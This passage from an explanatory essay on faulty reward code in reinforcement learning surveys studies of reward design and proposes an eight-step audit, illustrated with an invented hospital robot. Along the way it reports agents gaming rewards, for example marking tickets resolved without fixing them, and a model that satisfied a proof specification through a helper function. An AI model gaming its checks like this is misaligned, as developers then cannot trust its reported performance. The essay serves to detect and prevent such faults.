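Some of these faults lie outside the reward code, so a reviewer who reads only that code can miss them. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a June 2026 essay by Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes a simulated customer database for training a sales agent. Under heavy load, the database returns records several minutes old. The agent acts sensibly on these records but loses reward because the real state is different, so it learns to avoid the correct procedure and send marketing emails instead.

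In another example, the reward depends on a support ticket changing from "open" to "resolved", so the agent learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. The essay also lists rewards that clip or round away the difference between a great action and a mediocre one, environments that carry over data from the previous attempt, and slow requests that return a default value instead of raising an error. These default values teach a model that certain actions always succeed.

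Auriel W bases this on five years of reading records of training attempts, but gives no counts and doesn't say who or what wrote the faulty code. The essay's rule of thumb is to fix the environment before the model when more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment. That is a sensible threshold for investigating, but a rate below 5% doesn't guarantee safety, because even a rare error can ruin training if the model can learn to cause it.

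### Models that build the next model's training

Another worry is that models trained on faulty tasks will go on to write and check the tasks for their successors. Redwood Research comes closest to arguing this. It thinks errors like Anthropic's become more likely as companies hand development work to AI systems, because current systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check and seem likely to miss such faults. In the OpenAI review, it adds that flaws may be hard to remove later, since companies train new models partly on the output of older ones.

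Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to generate data and write code, and trained it early on with transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some whose training gave them a reason to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit could therefore pass from one generation of models to the next. But nobody has shown a fault passing through reward code in this way, from a badly trained model into a grader it wrote and then into the model trained with that grader.

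### What companies choose to disclose

The three recent disclosures all concern the same kind of fault, probably because companies and their critics watch for it. Outsiders care whether a model's reasoning is trustworthy, and a leak is easy to define, so OpenAI could build a scanner for it. A badly chosen threshold in one of thousands of graders is harder to define and less embarrassing to leave unmentioned. Anthropic says it patches incorrect reward signals when it finds them, but describes none in detail.

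Companies also decide how much to disclose about the faults they admit. Anthropic removed some text from its discussion of the leak to protect intellectual property. OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research and added answers to the group's most important questions before publishing, but Redwood Research writes that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

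None of these accounts establishes that a model wrote the faulty line. The companies' own records might not show whether one did, because the version history can list the engineer who submitted the code as its author even if a model wrote it.

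## How well people find faults in reward code

Somebody could in principle find a faulty line in a reward function by reading the code, whether a person or a model wrote it. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the advantages of generated rewards, because the reward logic "is transparent and can be inspected or debugged by a human". The best evidence on how well people find faults in practice concerns rewards that people wrote themselves, and it is not very encouraging. It also provides a baseline for judging generated rewards, since a faulty one may still be better than what an expert would have written.

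### An hour to choose four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 practitioners at companies and universities about their most recent reward function. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error (the 92% cited in the Eureka paper). To judge the reward function, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted some measure of performance. Only 2 scored example trajectories, which means calculating the total reward the code gives to a particular sequence of events.

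The Eureka paper also reports that 89% in this survey got unsatisfactory results, but that figure seems to be a percentage of answers, not people. Respondents could tick several answers, and 31 of the 35 ticks were for answers describing suboptimal behaviour. Four people ticked "no", so at most 20 of the 24 respondents (83%) got unsatisfactory results.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent on a small task. Most were graduate students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. The agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each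 combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could watch the agent, look at graphs of its progress and try again. The ten best would earn an extra $10.

Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task, meaning its best policy did worse than the intended one in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five of the rewards were right when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were right when they were as far apart as possible.

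One participant's reward shows how this happens:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The rewards are in a sensible order, but they can leave an agent with nothing to gain by leaving the water for distant food. An agent that stays at the water, hungry but never thirsty for long, earns about 0.5 per step. Suppose the food is 9 steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. A successful trip earns 9 × 0.5 on the way there, about 10 for ten meals before thirst returns, and 9 × −0.05 on the way back. That totals 14.05 over 28 steps, or 0.50 per step, which is no better than staying. On 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives, and if it then turns back, the average falls to about 0.39. When the food is only 3 steps away, the average is about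 0.66, so the agent goes to eat.

The same participant had described this problem during the session, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect it at the water. The reward function they submitted still included such a reward. Knowing about this type of fault was not enough here, because whether 0.5 is too much depends on the distance to the food and has to be calculated.

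According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants set the numbers by asking how good each state was compared with the others, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A reviewer who reads reward code the same way would probably approve the four numbers above. Nearly all participants (97%) also added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task without it, so people, like language models, tend to add terms that nobody asked for.

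Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one learning algorithm and fails with others. They used three standard algorithms to test every reward that participants had tried. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was right in at least the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of the algorithms.

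That figure probably overstates the problem. The required margin was 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or only 4 steps out of 200 per episode. Someone who had tried four rewards also had nine chances to exceed it. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%). Some differences were huge, though. With one algorithm, a discarded reward scored 138,092 and the participant's final choice scored 1,031.

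Even a careful reader can draw only limited conclusions from reward code, because a reward function can be overfit to particular training settings. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, each defined by four numbers, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order.

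This evidence comes from people who wrote the rewards themselves, and a fresh reader might find more faults than the author. Each agent trained in a single random layout, so some participants may never have seen the hardest layout. But participants had only four numbers to check, while a generated reward can have dozens of lines.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Experts with far more than an hour also publish faulty rewards. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten closely. They propose eight "sanity checks":

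| Check | What to look for | What the published rewards showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 papers; no guarantee in any of the 8 of these studied closely |
| 2. Wrong preferences | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards rank crashing halfway above staying parked |
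| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would cause |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained agent shows unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case; one racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of its racing line |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
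| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. One of the seven rewards that prefer a crash is for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

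Only two rewards preferred parking to a certain crash, and even those accept very frequent crashes. One of them trains a car to cross a junction. It subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds (20 steps), that a crash happens halfway (10 steps), and that a car which never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds (100 steps). Without discounting, the returns are:

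G(success) = 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

G(crash) = −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

G(parked) = −100 × 0.01 = −1

Driving and parking are equally good when −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving if the car completes more than about five crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash every (0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 20 metres, or roughly 110 metres.

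By the paper's rough estimate, a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 kilometres per crash. For this reward to require the same level of safety, with everything else unchanged, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. The comparison is a little unfair, since junctions are more dangerous than most stretches of road. Still, a reader who sees a penalty of 10 next to a reward of 1 has no reason to suspect that the penalty is too small by a factor of thousands.

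The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that many of the papers use, barely penalises collisions. It adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as a number between 0 and 1. The largest possible collision penalty therefore cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Perhaps the designers expected the damage values to be much larger.

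One argument for small collision penalties is that large ones can teach an agent to avoid the task. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, so that the final reward accurately reflects the risk.

Peer reviewers accepted these reward functions, but most of the papers left out details needed to calculate the rewards. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers. They then found, without any training runs, that most of the functions gave a crash a higher reward than staying parked. This is the best evidence in favour of reading reward code, as long as the reader also calculates the reward for specific events.

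The checks also have limits. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It objects that traffic has too many possible situations for anyone to work out by hand whether a reward encourages some unwanted behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the second check into a number for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The number can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from what they really want.

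The rewards generated by Eureka and Text2Reward don't look unusually bad compared with these human-written driving rewards. But the people who would review generated rewards are largely the same people who wrote the driving rewards, and the poor quality of what they wrote is a reason to expect little from casual review.

### What watching an agent reveals

Practitioners mostly judge rewards by watching the behavior they produce, which reveals things that the code doesn't. In the Eureka experiment where a person commented on a running humanoid, GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized energy use, strained joints and falling. The person reported that the result looked like a squat jump. After one revision the humanoid waddled like a duck with its torso very low, and after another it hopped on one foot. No line in these versions explicitly rewards squatting, waddling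 or hopping, so to predict them a reader would have to work out how this particular body could earn the most reward.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students who had no part in the research videos of the resulting agent and Eureka's faster one, in random order, and most preferred the resulting agent. That agent took five reward functions to produce, one per round, whereas the automatic search could try up to 400. Feedback based on a few minutes of watching apparently gave GPT-4 information about good running that hundreds of speed scores did not.

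All 20 viewers judged the same pair of agents, however, so the study can't show how often watching finds a fault. In the same experiment, watching also failed to reveal some faults. In the second round the person noted that "the legs are indeed alternating", as though the new term for leg movement had worked, although a fixed pose can also earn that reward. No one commented on the faulty penalty for jumping. The person found the dropped penalty for a low torso by looking at the code.

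Watching an agent works least well for finding rare behaviour. If a reward makes the agent do something dangerous in one episode out of a thousand, a person who watches 20 episodes has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

### Reviewing code that models write

Research on model-written code in general gives some idea of the faults that reviewers of generated rewards may face. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that bugs are widespread and that studies most often report functional and stability bugs. Functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing, are a particular problem in a reward function because training still runs and produces an agent. The survey attributes a substantial share of bugs to hallucination and reports that some domain-specific or complicated bugs still need a person to fix them.

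People may not have time to look for faults in reward code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of code review from what practitioners have written about it. One post it draws on describes a company where AI reviews 769 AI-written changes a month, or about 35 per working day. If each change took 15 minutes to read, one person would need almost nine hours a day to read them all. Opinions like these can show how developers see their work, but they can't establish what share of faults reviewers catch or whether confident reviewers are right more often.

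*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) measures catch rates, but the reviewers are language models. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, Claude found all five every time. Other bugs broke only the conventions of a particular field. One function divided an insurance premium by 365 instead of the actual number of days, and another scheduled aircraft maintenance only after both of two limits had passed, when either should have been enough. Across four models from three families, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was.

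Five functions are a very small sample, but it matters for reward code whether a fault is visible in the code itself. A reviewer can spot a misspelt variable by reading the code, but can tell that a collision penalty of 10 is wrong only by knowing how often the car is allowed to crash. Neither a person nor a model can get that from the code. A comment stating the intended crash rate would let the reviewer check the penalty against it.

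All three of these works concern general code. None of the studies of rewards measures how often a person who reads a generated reward finds the fault in it. Booth and colleagues tested people who were writing rewards, Knox and colleagues examined human-written ones, and Eureka's viewers saw only videos. Wang and colleagues had a language model, rather than people, label 49 reward functions.

Ma and colleagues accidentally provided the nearest thing to a test of whether people notice faults in reward code. They printed the block-pushing reward as an example of readable code, apparently without noticing that it tracks only one of the two blocks.

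## How to audit generated reward code

Simple arithmetic and tests can expose many faults that casual reading misses. The eight steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Each draws on published methods, but nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for some steps is limited.

The example is an invented hospital robot. It stands at a shelf where the east and west wings meet, picks one parcel and drives 60 metres to the room on the label, which ends the episode. Its top speed is 3 metres per second. The hospital's request was: "Deliver parcels quickly. Keep to 1.5 metres per second and don't bump into people." A language model wrote this reward, which runs once a second:

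```python
def reward(robot):
    r = -0.05
    if robot.delivered_parcel:
        r += 10.0
    if robot.bumped_someone:
        r -= 1.0
    if robot.speed > 2.5:      # serious speeding
        r -= 0.02
    elif robot.speed > 1.5:    # mild speeding
        r -= 0.1 * (robot.speed - 1.5)
    if robot.x < 0:            # stay near the charger
        r -= 0.1
    return r
```

The position x is negative in the west wing. Training doesn't discount (γ = 1), so a trip's score is the sum of its rewards. The code has three faults. The penalty for a bump is too small, the penalty for serious speeding is 0.02 but should be 0.2, and the code adds a penalty on the west wing that nobody asked for.

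### 1. List every constant and every term

The auditor writes down each number with its unit, its source and the reason for it:

| Number | Unit | Source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | penalty per second | model | none |
| 10 | reward per parcel | model | none |
| 1 | penalty per bump | model | none |
| 2.5 | metres per second | model | "serious speeding" |
| 0.02 | penalty per second above 2.5 m/s | model | none |
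| 1.5 | metres per second | hospital | speed rule |
| 0.1 | penalty per second, for each m/s above 1.5 | model | none |
| 0 | metres from the shelf | model | "stay near the charger" |
| 0.1 | penalty per second in the west wing | model | "stay near the charger" |

Only one of the nine numbers comes from the hospital. The auditor then compares the terms with the request. The hospital asked for deliveries, speed, a speed limit and no bumps, but never mentioned a charger. The comment on the charger term is weak evidence that the term belongs there, because the same model wrote both. If the hospital can't give a reason for the term, it should be removed.

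The list should record what each weight multiplies, because a penalty can be small even when its weight is large. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited a reward for language models that search for documents and cite them. The reward put a weight of 0.55 on a "hacking rate", which was the average of seven yes-or-no flags. Citing a document that the model had never retrieved set one flag, so it lowered the reward by only 0.55/7, or about 0.08, while answer quality had a weight of 1.15.

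For a function this short, the list takes perhaps half an hour. It can't show that a requested term has the wrong value, since the values of 1 for a bump and 0.02 for speeding look no worse than the other unexplained constants. It also won't reveal an outcome that neither the request nor the code mentions, such as the robot blocking the lift. No study has measured how many faults such lists catch.

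### 2. Work out the exchange rates

Dividing each penalty by the price of a second turns it into something that ward staff can judge:

- One bump costs as much as 20 seconds of delay.
- Each second at 2 metres per second costs as much as one extra second of delay.
- Each second in the west wing costs as much as two extra seconds of delay.

Suppose the staff say they would rather have the robot wait ten minutes than bump into a patient. The penalty for waiting ten minutes is 600 × 0.05 = 30, so the penalty for a bump should be 30 instead of 1. A penalty that high could teach the robot not to move at all, so the probe runs in step 7 need to check for this.

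The rates also depend on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a one-second delay just before delivery would take 0.1 off the 10 points, in addition to the 0.05 penalty. A bump would then be equivalent to only about 7 seconds of delay.

This step takes minutes, and there is good evidence that it finds faults. Knox and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic to find that most of the published driving rewards they checked scored a crash above staying parked. But the step only covers the cases that someone thinks to check. An auditor who calculates the reward for speeding at 2 metres per second gets a reasonable answer and doesn't notice the fault above 2.5 metres per second.

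### 3. Score good and bad trips by hand

The auditor writes down a few trips, asks the staff to rank them, and compares that ranking with the scores:

| Trip of 60 metres | Staff rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| East wing at 1.5 m/s | 1= | 8.0 |
| West wing at 1.5 m/s | 1= | 4.0 |
| East wing at 1.5 m/s, waiting 30 seconds for people to pass | 3 | 6.5 |
| East wing at 2.5 m/s | 4 | 6.4 |
| East wing at 3 m/s | 5 | 8.6 |
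| East wing at 1.5 m/s, bumping into someone instead of waiting | 6 | 7.0 |

All three faults show up. The fastest trip scores highest, bumping into someone scores higher than waiting, and deliveries to the west wing score lowest. As long as the shelf holds a parcel for the east wing, a well-trained robot will leave the west-wing parcels there.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns the comparison into one number. Count the pairs of trips that the staff and the reward rank the same way (P), the pairs they rank in opposite ways (Q), the pairs tied only in the reward's scores (X₀) and the pairs tied only in the staff's ranking (Y₀). The coefficient is

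(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Here P = 5, Q = 9, X₀ = 0 and Y₀ = 1, which gives −0.28. It rises to 1 if the penalties are 30 for a bump and 0.2 for serious speeding, with no penalty for the west wing.

In a study of 11 practitioners, participants picked a reward that trained a good agent 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. The task was the hungry-and-thirsty grid on which Booth and colleagues found many errors. However, the sample was small, and picking a reward from a list is easier than writing or repairing one.

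This step depends on the choice of trips. Without the trip at 3 metres per second, the test would miss the speeding fault. To avoid relying on imagination, an auditor can take recorded behaviour and make it worse in exactly one respect. Liu and colleagues did this with their search agents by changing only a citation in a recorded answer, replacing it with a real document that the agent had never retrieved. The edited answer should score lower. But when a program tried up to eight replacements and kept the highest-scoring one, 6.7% of the edited answers scored at least as well as the originals.

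An extra penalty of 1.2 for such citations reduced this rate to zero across 593 questions. But more penalties don't always make a reward safer. With a larger set of penalties, the rate was 3.4%, because swapping the citation sometimes removed another penalty that the original answer had incurred. In one case, the swap lost 0.39 under the reward with fewer penalties, but under the larger set, removing the other penalty added back 0.8.

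Liu and colleagues then trained one agent on the original reward and one on the repaired reward. The repair raised citation precision by 2.0 percentage points, but on one of three question sets they could not rule out a loss of accuracy larger than the limit set beforehand. The audit had found a real loophole, but the extra penalty applied in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts, and the agent trained on the repaired reward was no less likely to cite documents it had not retrieved.

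### 4. Sweep the inputs and test properties

A sweep changes one input in small steps and prints the result. For speed it gives:

| Speed (m/s) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per second | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The drop after 2.5 is obvious, and it exposes the misplaced decimal point. A property test turns the same idea into a rule that a program can check on thousands of inputs. Three properties make sense for this robot:

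- More speed above the limit never costs less.
- Moving a trip to the same place in the other wing doesn't change its score.
- Adding a bump to a trip lowers its score.

The code breaks the first two rules. It satisfies the rule about bumps, even though the penalty for a bump is off by a factor of 30, because rules like these test the direction of an effect, not its size. Such tests would also catch both faults in Eureka's main hand reward: the shrinking speed penalty and the rotation term that depends on signs.

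Code can pass the tests and still make speeding worthwhile. With the penalty corrected to 0.2, the code meets the speed rule, and at up to 3 metres per second it rewards keeping to the limit. But the penalty stays at 0.2 however fast the robot goes, while the trip takes less time, so a robot capable of more than 7.5 metres per second would score higher by ignoring the limit.

Writing the tests might take an hour, but rerunning them on each new version takes almost no effort, which matters when a language model rewrites the function in each round.

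### 5. Let a program look for faults

**Fuzzing** means feeding a program many awkward inputs to see what breaks. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to graders for maths answers, commands to other software, and small programs. Ray planted typical bugs in one version of each grader, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a reply, and wrote a stricter version for comparison. A script then generated bad answers by category, such as two contradictory final answers or a program that prints the expected output without computing it. Any answer that the buggy grader accepted and the strict one rejected pointed to a fault.

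Over ten runs, the buggy graders accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. These rates say little about graders in general, since Ray chose both the bugs and the test cases. The experiments with single repairs are more useful:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted after each repair |
|---|---|
| Maths (of 120) | 100 at first; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; still 28 after checking for contradictions; 0 after tightening the numerical comparison |
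| Commands (of 500) | 437 at first; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 0 after three more repairs |
| Programs (of 100) | 55 at first; 26 after ignoring printed text; 0 after adding hidden tests |

Ray also ran three open-source checkers on some of the cases. The maths checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wanted. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the replies, compared with 90% for math-verify. jsonschema also accepted no wrong answers, but it couldn't read any of the replies, so this result doesn't show that it can reject wrong answers. A fuzzing report should therefore include the share of inputs that the grader could read.

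A simple search that used only the buggy graders' scores found an exploit within four attempts in every trial. It chose from a fixed set of prepared answers, so a language model in training might take longer, but Ray did not train one. The whole experiment ran in ordinary Python without a graphics processor, so limited computing power is no reason to skip this step.

**Static and formal checks** examine code without relying on sample inputs. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) used them on 174 programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to control steel rolling. Each program sets how much to thin the slab in the next pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

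The audit used interval analysis, which calculates the range of possible results from the ranges of the inputs. If the thickness is between 5 and 110 millimetres and the target between 5 and 15, the thickness minus the target must lie between −10 and 105 millimetres. The team also wrote 11 specifications, such as "never roll the slab thinner than the target", and used a solver called Z3 to search for inputs that break them. If Z3 can show that no such inputs exist, the specification holds for every valid input. Where the code was too complicated for Z3, the team tested it on 207 inputs instead.

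Z3 proved that all 174 programs met the three safety specifications, and the whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. But the audit had three weaknesses.

The 207 test inputs missed a violation in the best program. One specification required larger reductions for thicker slabs, but the program cut 2.0 millimetres from a slab of 7.00 millimetres and only 0.7 from one of 7.05. At 7.05, the 2.05 millimetres left to cut narrowly exceeded the largest cut allowed, so the program applied another rule.

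The checker also had bugs. An early version "proved" this property for 63 programs, including the best one, because it skipped a line it couldn't translate and used an outdated value. Another check compared a formula with itself, so all 174 programs passed. Auditors can test their own checks by planting known faults one at a time, much as Arunkumar and colleagues built seven faulty graders by corrupting one stage of the reward calculation in each.

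The list of specifications was also incomplete. None of them required the program to make progress, although one line would have been enough to do so. On 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs, the best program got stuck. On one of these, it repeatedly requested a cut of 0.5 millimetres, which the simulator ignored because the minimum was 1 millimetre.

The number of warnings was no guide to quality either. Its correlation with performance was 0.16, meaning that better programs had slightly more warnings, probably because they were longer.

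Reward code is also made of short arithmetic and "if" statements, so the same tools apply. For the delivery robot, interval analysis shows that the reward for one second lies between −1.25 and 9.95. Z3 can search for two speeds above the limit where the higher one is penalized less, and would find a pair such as 2.6 and 2.5. If 0.2 replaced 0.02, Z3 would prove that no such pair exists.

Proofs about reward functions are weaker than proofs about controllers because they show what the robot has an incentive to do, not what it will do. For example, proving that the penalty never falls as speed rises doesn't show that the robot will keep to the speed limit. The proofs also cover only a single step, while reward flooding and lightly penalized bumps only become visible over a whole trip. Real reward code is also harder to translate. Eureka's functions are full of exponentials, which solvers like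 Z3 handle badly, and Siboni's team had to fall back on tests wherever the code used arrays or helper functions.

A formal specification can itself be a faulty reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned its reward by writing programs that a proof checker accepted. Some specifications contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model satisfied them by calling that function without solving the problem.

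### 6. Measure the distance to a trusted reward

If a trusted reward exists, a program can compare the generated reward with it without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the optimal behaviour.

EPIC, a measure from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes both effects. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′, by

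C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and E is the average over them. If shaping adds a bonus for reaching s′, it also lowers the rewards for moving on from s′, so the average of γR(s′, A, S′) falls by as much as the bonus. The two changes cancel. The next term does the same for s, and the last removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps:

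distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the robot example, the reward depends only on the state after each step, so the adjustment just subtracts a constant. Suppose the sample covers 1,000 seconds, half of them in each wing, with 25 deliveries and 5 bumps. If a version's only fault is that its penalty for bumps is too small, its distance from the corrected reward is about 0.43. If the sample contains no bumps, the distance is 0.

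A version whose only fault is the west-wing penalty has an EPIC distance of only about 0.01, even though the penalty determines which patients get their parcels. EPIC is poor at detecting small penalties that apply every second because the correlation it uses mostly reflects rare, large rewards.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze. Agents trained on two learned rewards with distances of up to 0.07 did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on two others with distances above 0.5 failed. They also built a reward identical to the true one except for a large prize at a place that random movement rarely reaches. Its distance was 0.017 on a sample of random movement, although agents trained on it failed. Adding an expert's movements to the sample raised the distance to 0.40. A rough estimate took 17 seconds, and the most precise ones took less than two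 hours.

EPIC doesn't account for how the environment works, so it can count differences on impossible steps, such as driving through a wall. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are often inaccurate on such steps, and proposes a variant called DARD. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of measures that average each reward over the states an action can lead to. A STARC distance of 0 then means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

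A small STARC distance guarantees a limit on how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the other reward, and a large one guarantees that a substantial loss is possible. EPIC limits the loss only relative to the size of the reward numbers, and two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for STARC, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.9 instead of 0, though the estimates still ranked the other rewards correctly.

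Most people generate a reward function because they don't have one they trust. These measures are therefore most useful for later versions, when a model has rewritten an approved reward function.

### 7. Make probe runs

The earlier steps concern the best policy, but training may produce a different one. A probe run trains an agent briefly and records each component of the reward separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends saving every attempt in full, along with its reward components and markers for suspicious behaviour. The total score alone doesn't reveal gaming, because gaming also raises it.

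Logging the reward's components isn't enough either. If the delivery robot learns to drive at 3 metres per second, its log shows an average speeding penalty of 0.4 per trip, which looks like an occasional lapse. A separate count of the seconds spent above 1.5 metres per second would show that it is speeding all the time. The hospital should also count bumps and compare waiting times in the two wings. In the steel experiment, the reward penalised passes that exceeded the mill's force and torque limits, but the program with the highest reward still exceeded them 13 times in 81 test jobs, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written program.

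The auditor then repeats the run with each constant halved and doubled. Eight of the robot's nine constants can change in this way (the ninth is 0), which makes 16 variants. By the arithmetic, only four of them change what a perfectly trained robot does:

| Change | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a bump doubled | waits 30 seconds instead of bumping into someone |
| Penalty per second halved | the same |
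| Threshold of 2.5 m/s doubled | keeps to 1.5 m/s |
| Threshold of 1.5 m/s doubled | slows from 3 to 2.5 m/s |

Raising the threshold for serious speeding stops the robot from speeding, which makes no sense, so the auditor would immediately check the faulty line. But doubling the faulty 0.02 penalty changes nothing, because the robot keeps speeding until the penalty reaches 0.05. Halving or doubling the west-wing penalty also has no effect, because the robot avoids the west in every case. The auditor should therefore also switch each term off completely.

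Rescoring recorded behaviour is a quick first version of this test because it needs no new training. Liu and colleagues did this with their extra penalty for unretrieved citations set at different sizes. At a quarter of the penalty's full size, 4.0% of the edited answers still scored at least as well as the originals. At half size, 3.2% did, and at full and double size, none did.

Probe runs take more compute than any other step. Running the original and its 16 variants once each takes 17 runs. Using three seeds for each takes 51, about an eighth of the 400 agents that a full Eureka search can train. Using only one seed would be risky. When Cardenoso and Caarls retrained agents on their final rewards with four new seeds, some rewards did much worse than they had with the seed used to select them.

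Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of its code-writing system AlphaEvolve, suggests using two or three trial runs to set the weights and substantially raising the weight of any penalty the system ignores. It gives no data to support either suggestion.

A probe run can't reveal the west-wing penalty if every simulated parcel goes to the east wing. Short runs also miss exploits that appear late. Automatic warnings can do harm, as false alarms did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

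### 8. Record who wrote and approved what

The last step is a written record of each change. For the price of a bump it might look like this:

```text
Change:       penalty for a bump, 1.0 -> 30.0
Written by:   language model (name, version, prompt)
Changed by:   auditor, after step 2
Reason:       staff prefer a ten-minute wait to a bump
Approved by:  ward manager
Review if:    robot gets faster, or bumps exceed 1 per 1,000 trips
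```

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a fuller document with six sections: basic details of the system, its goals, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. It includes questions about how the designers chose the scale of each reward term, and about which measures they watch but deliberately keep out of the reward, and why. The maintenance section lists events that should trigger a review and includes a log of changes, so that the report is updated as the system changes.

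The proposal predates most generated rewards, so it has no entry for the model and prompt that produced each line of code. Such an entry is worth adding because GPT-4 apparently copied constants from worked examples in Text2Reward's prompts. With a record of the prompts, a team could trace every reward that contains the same copied number.

Recording each change takes a few minutes and doesn't find faults by itself. Gilbert and colleagues wrote reports for a chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller, but did not test whether such reports prevent mistakes. The main argument for keeping records is that, without them, outsiders still can't tell whether people or models wrote most of the faulty code that AI companies have disclosed.

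### Does an audit cancel the saving from automation?

The reason for generating rewards is to save human work, and an audit puts some of that work back. The table gives rough guesses of the cost for the delivery robot, along with the faults that each step finds:

| Step | Cheap bump | Cheap serious speeding | West-wing penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List | no | no | yes | half an hour |
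| 2. Exchange rates | yes | no | yes | half an hour |
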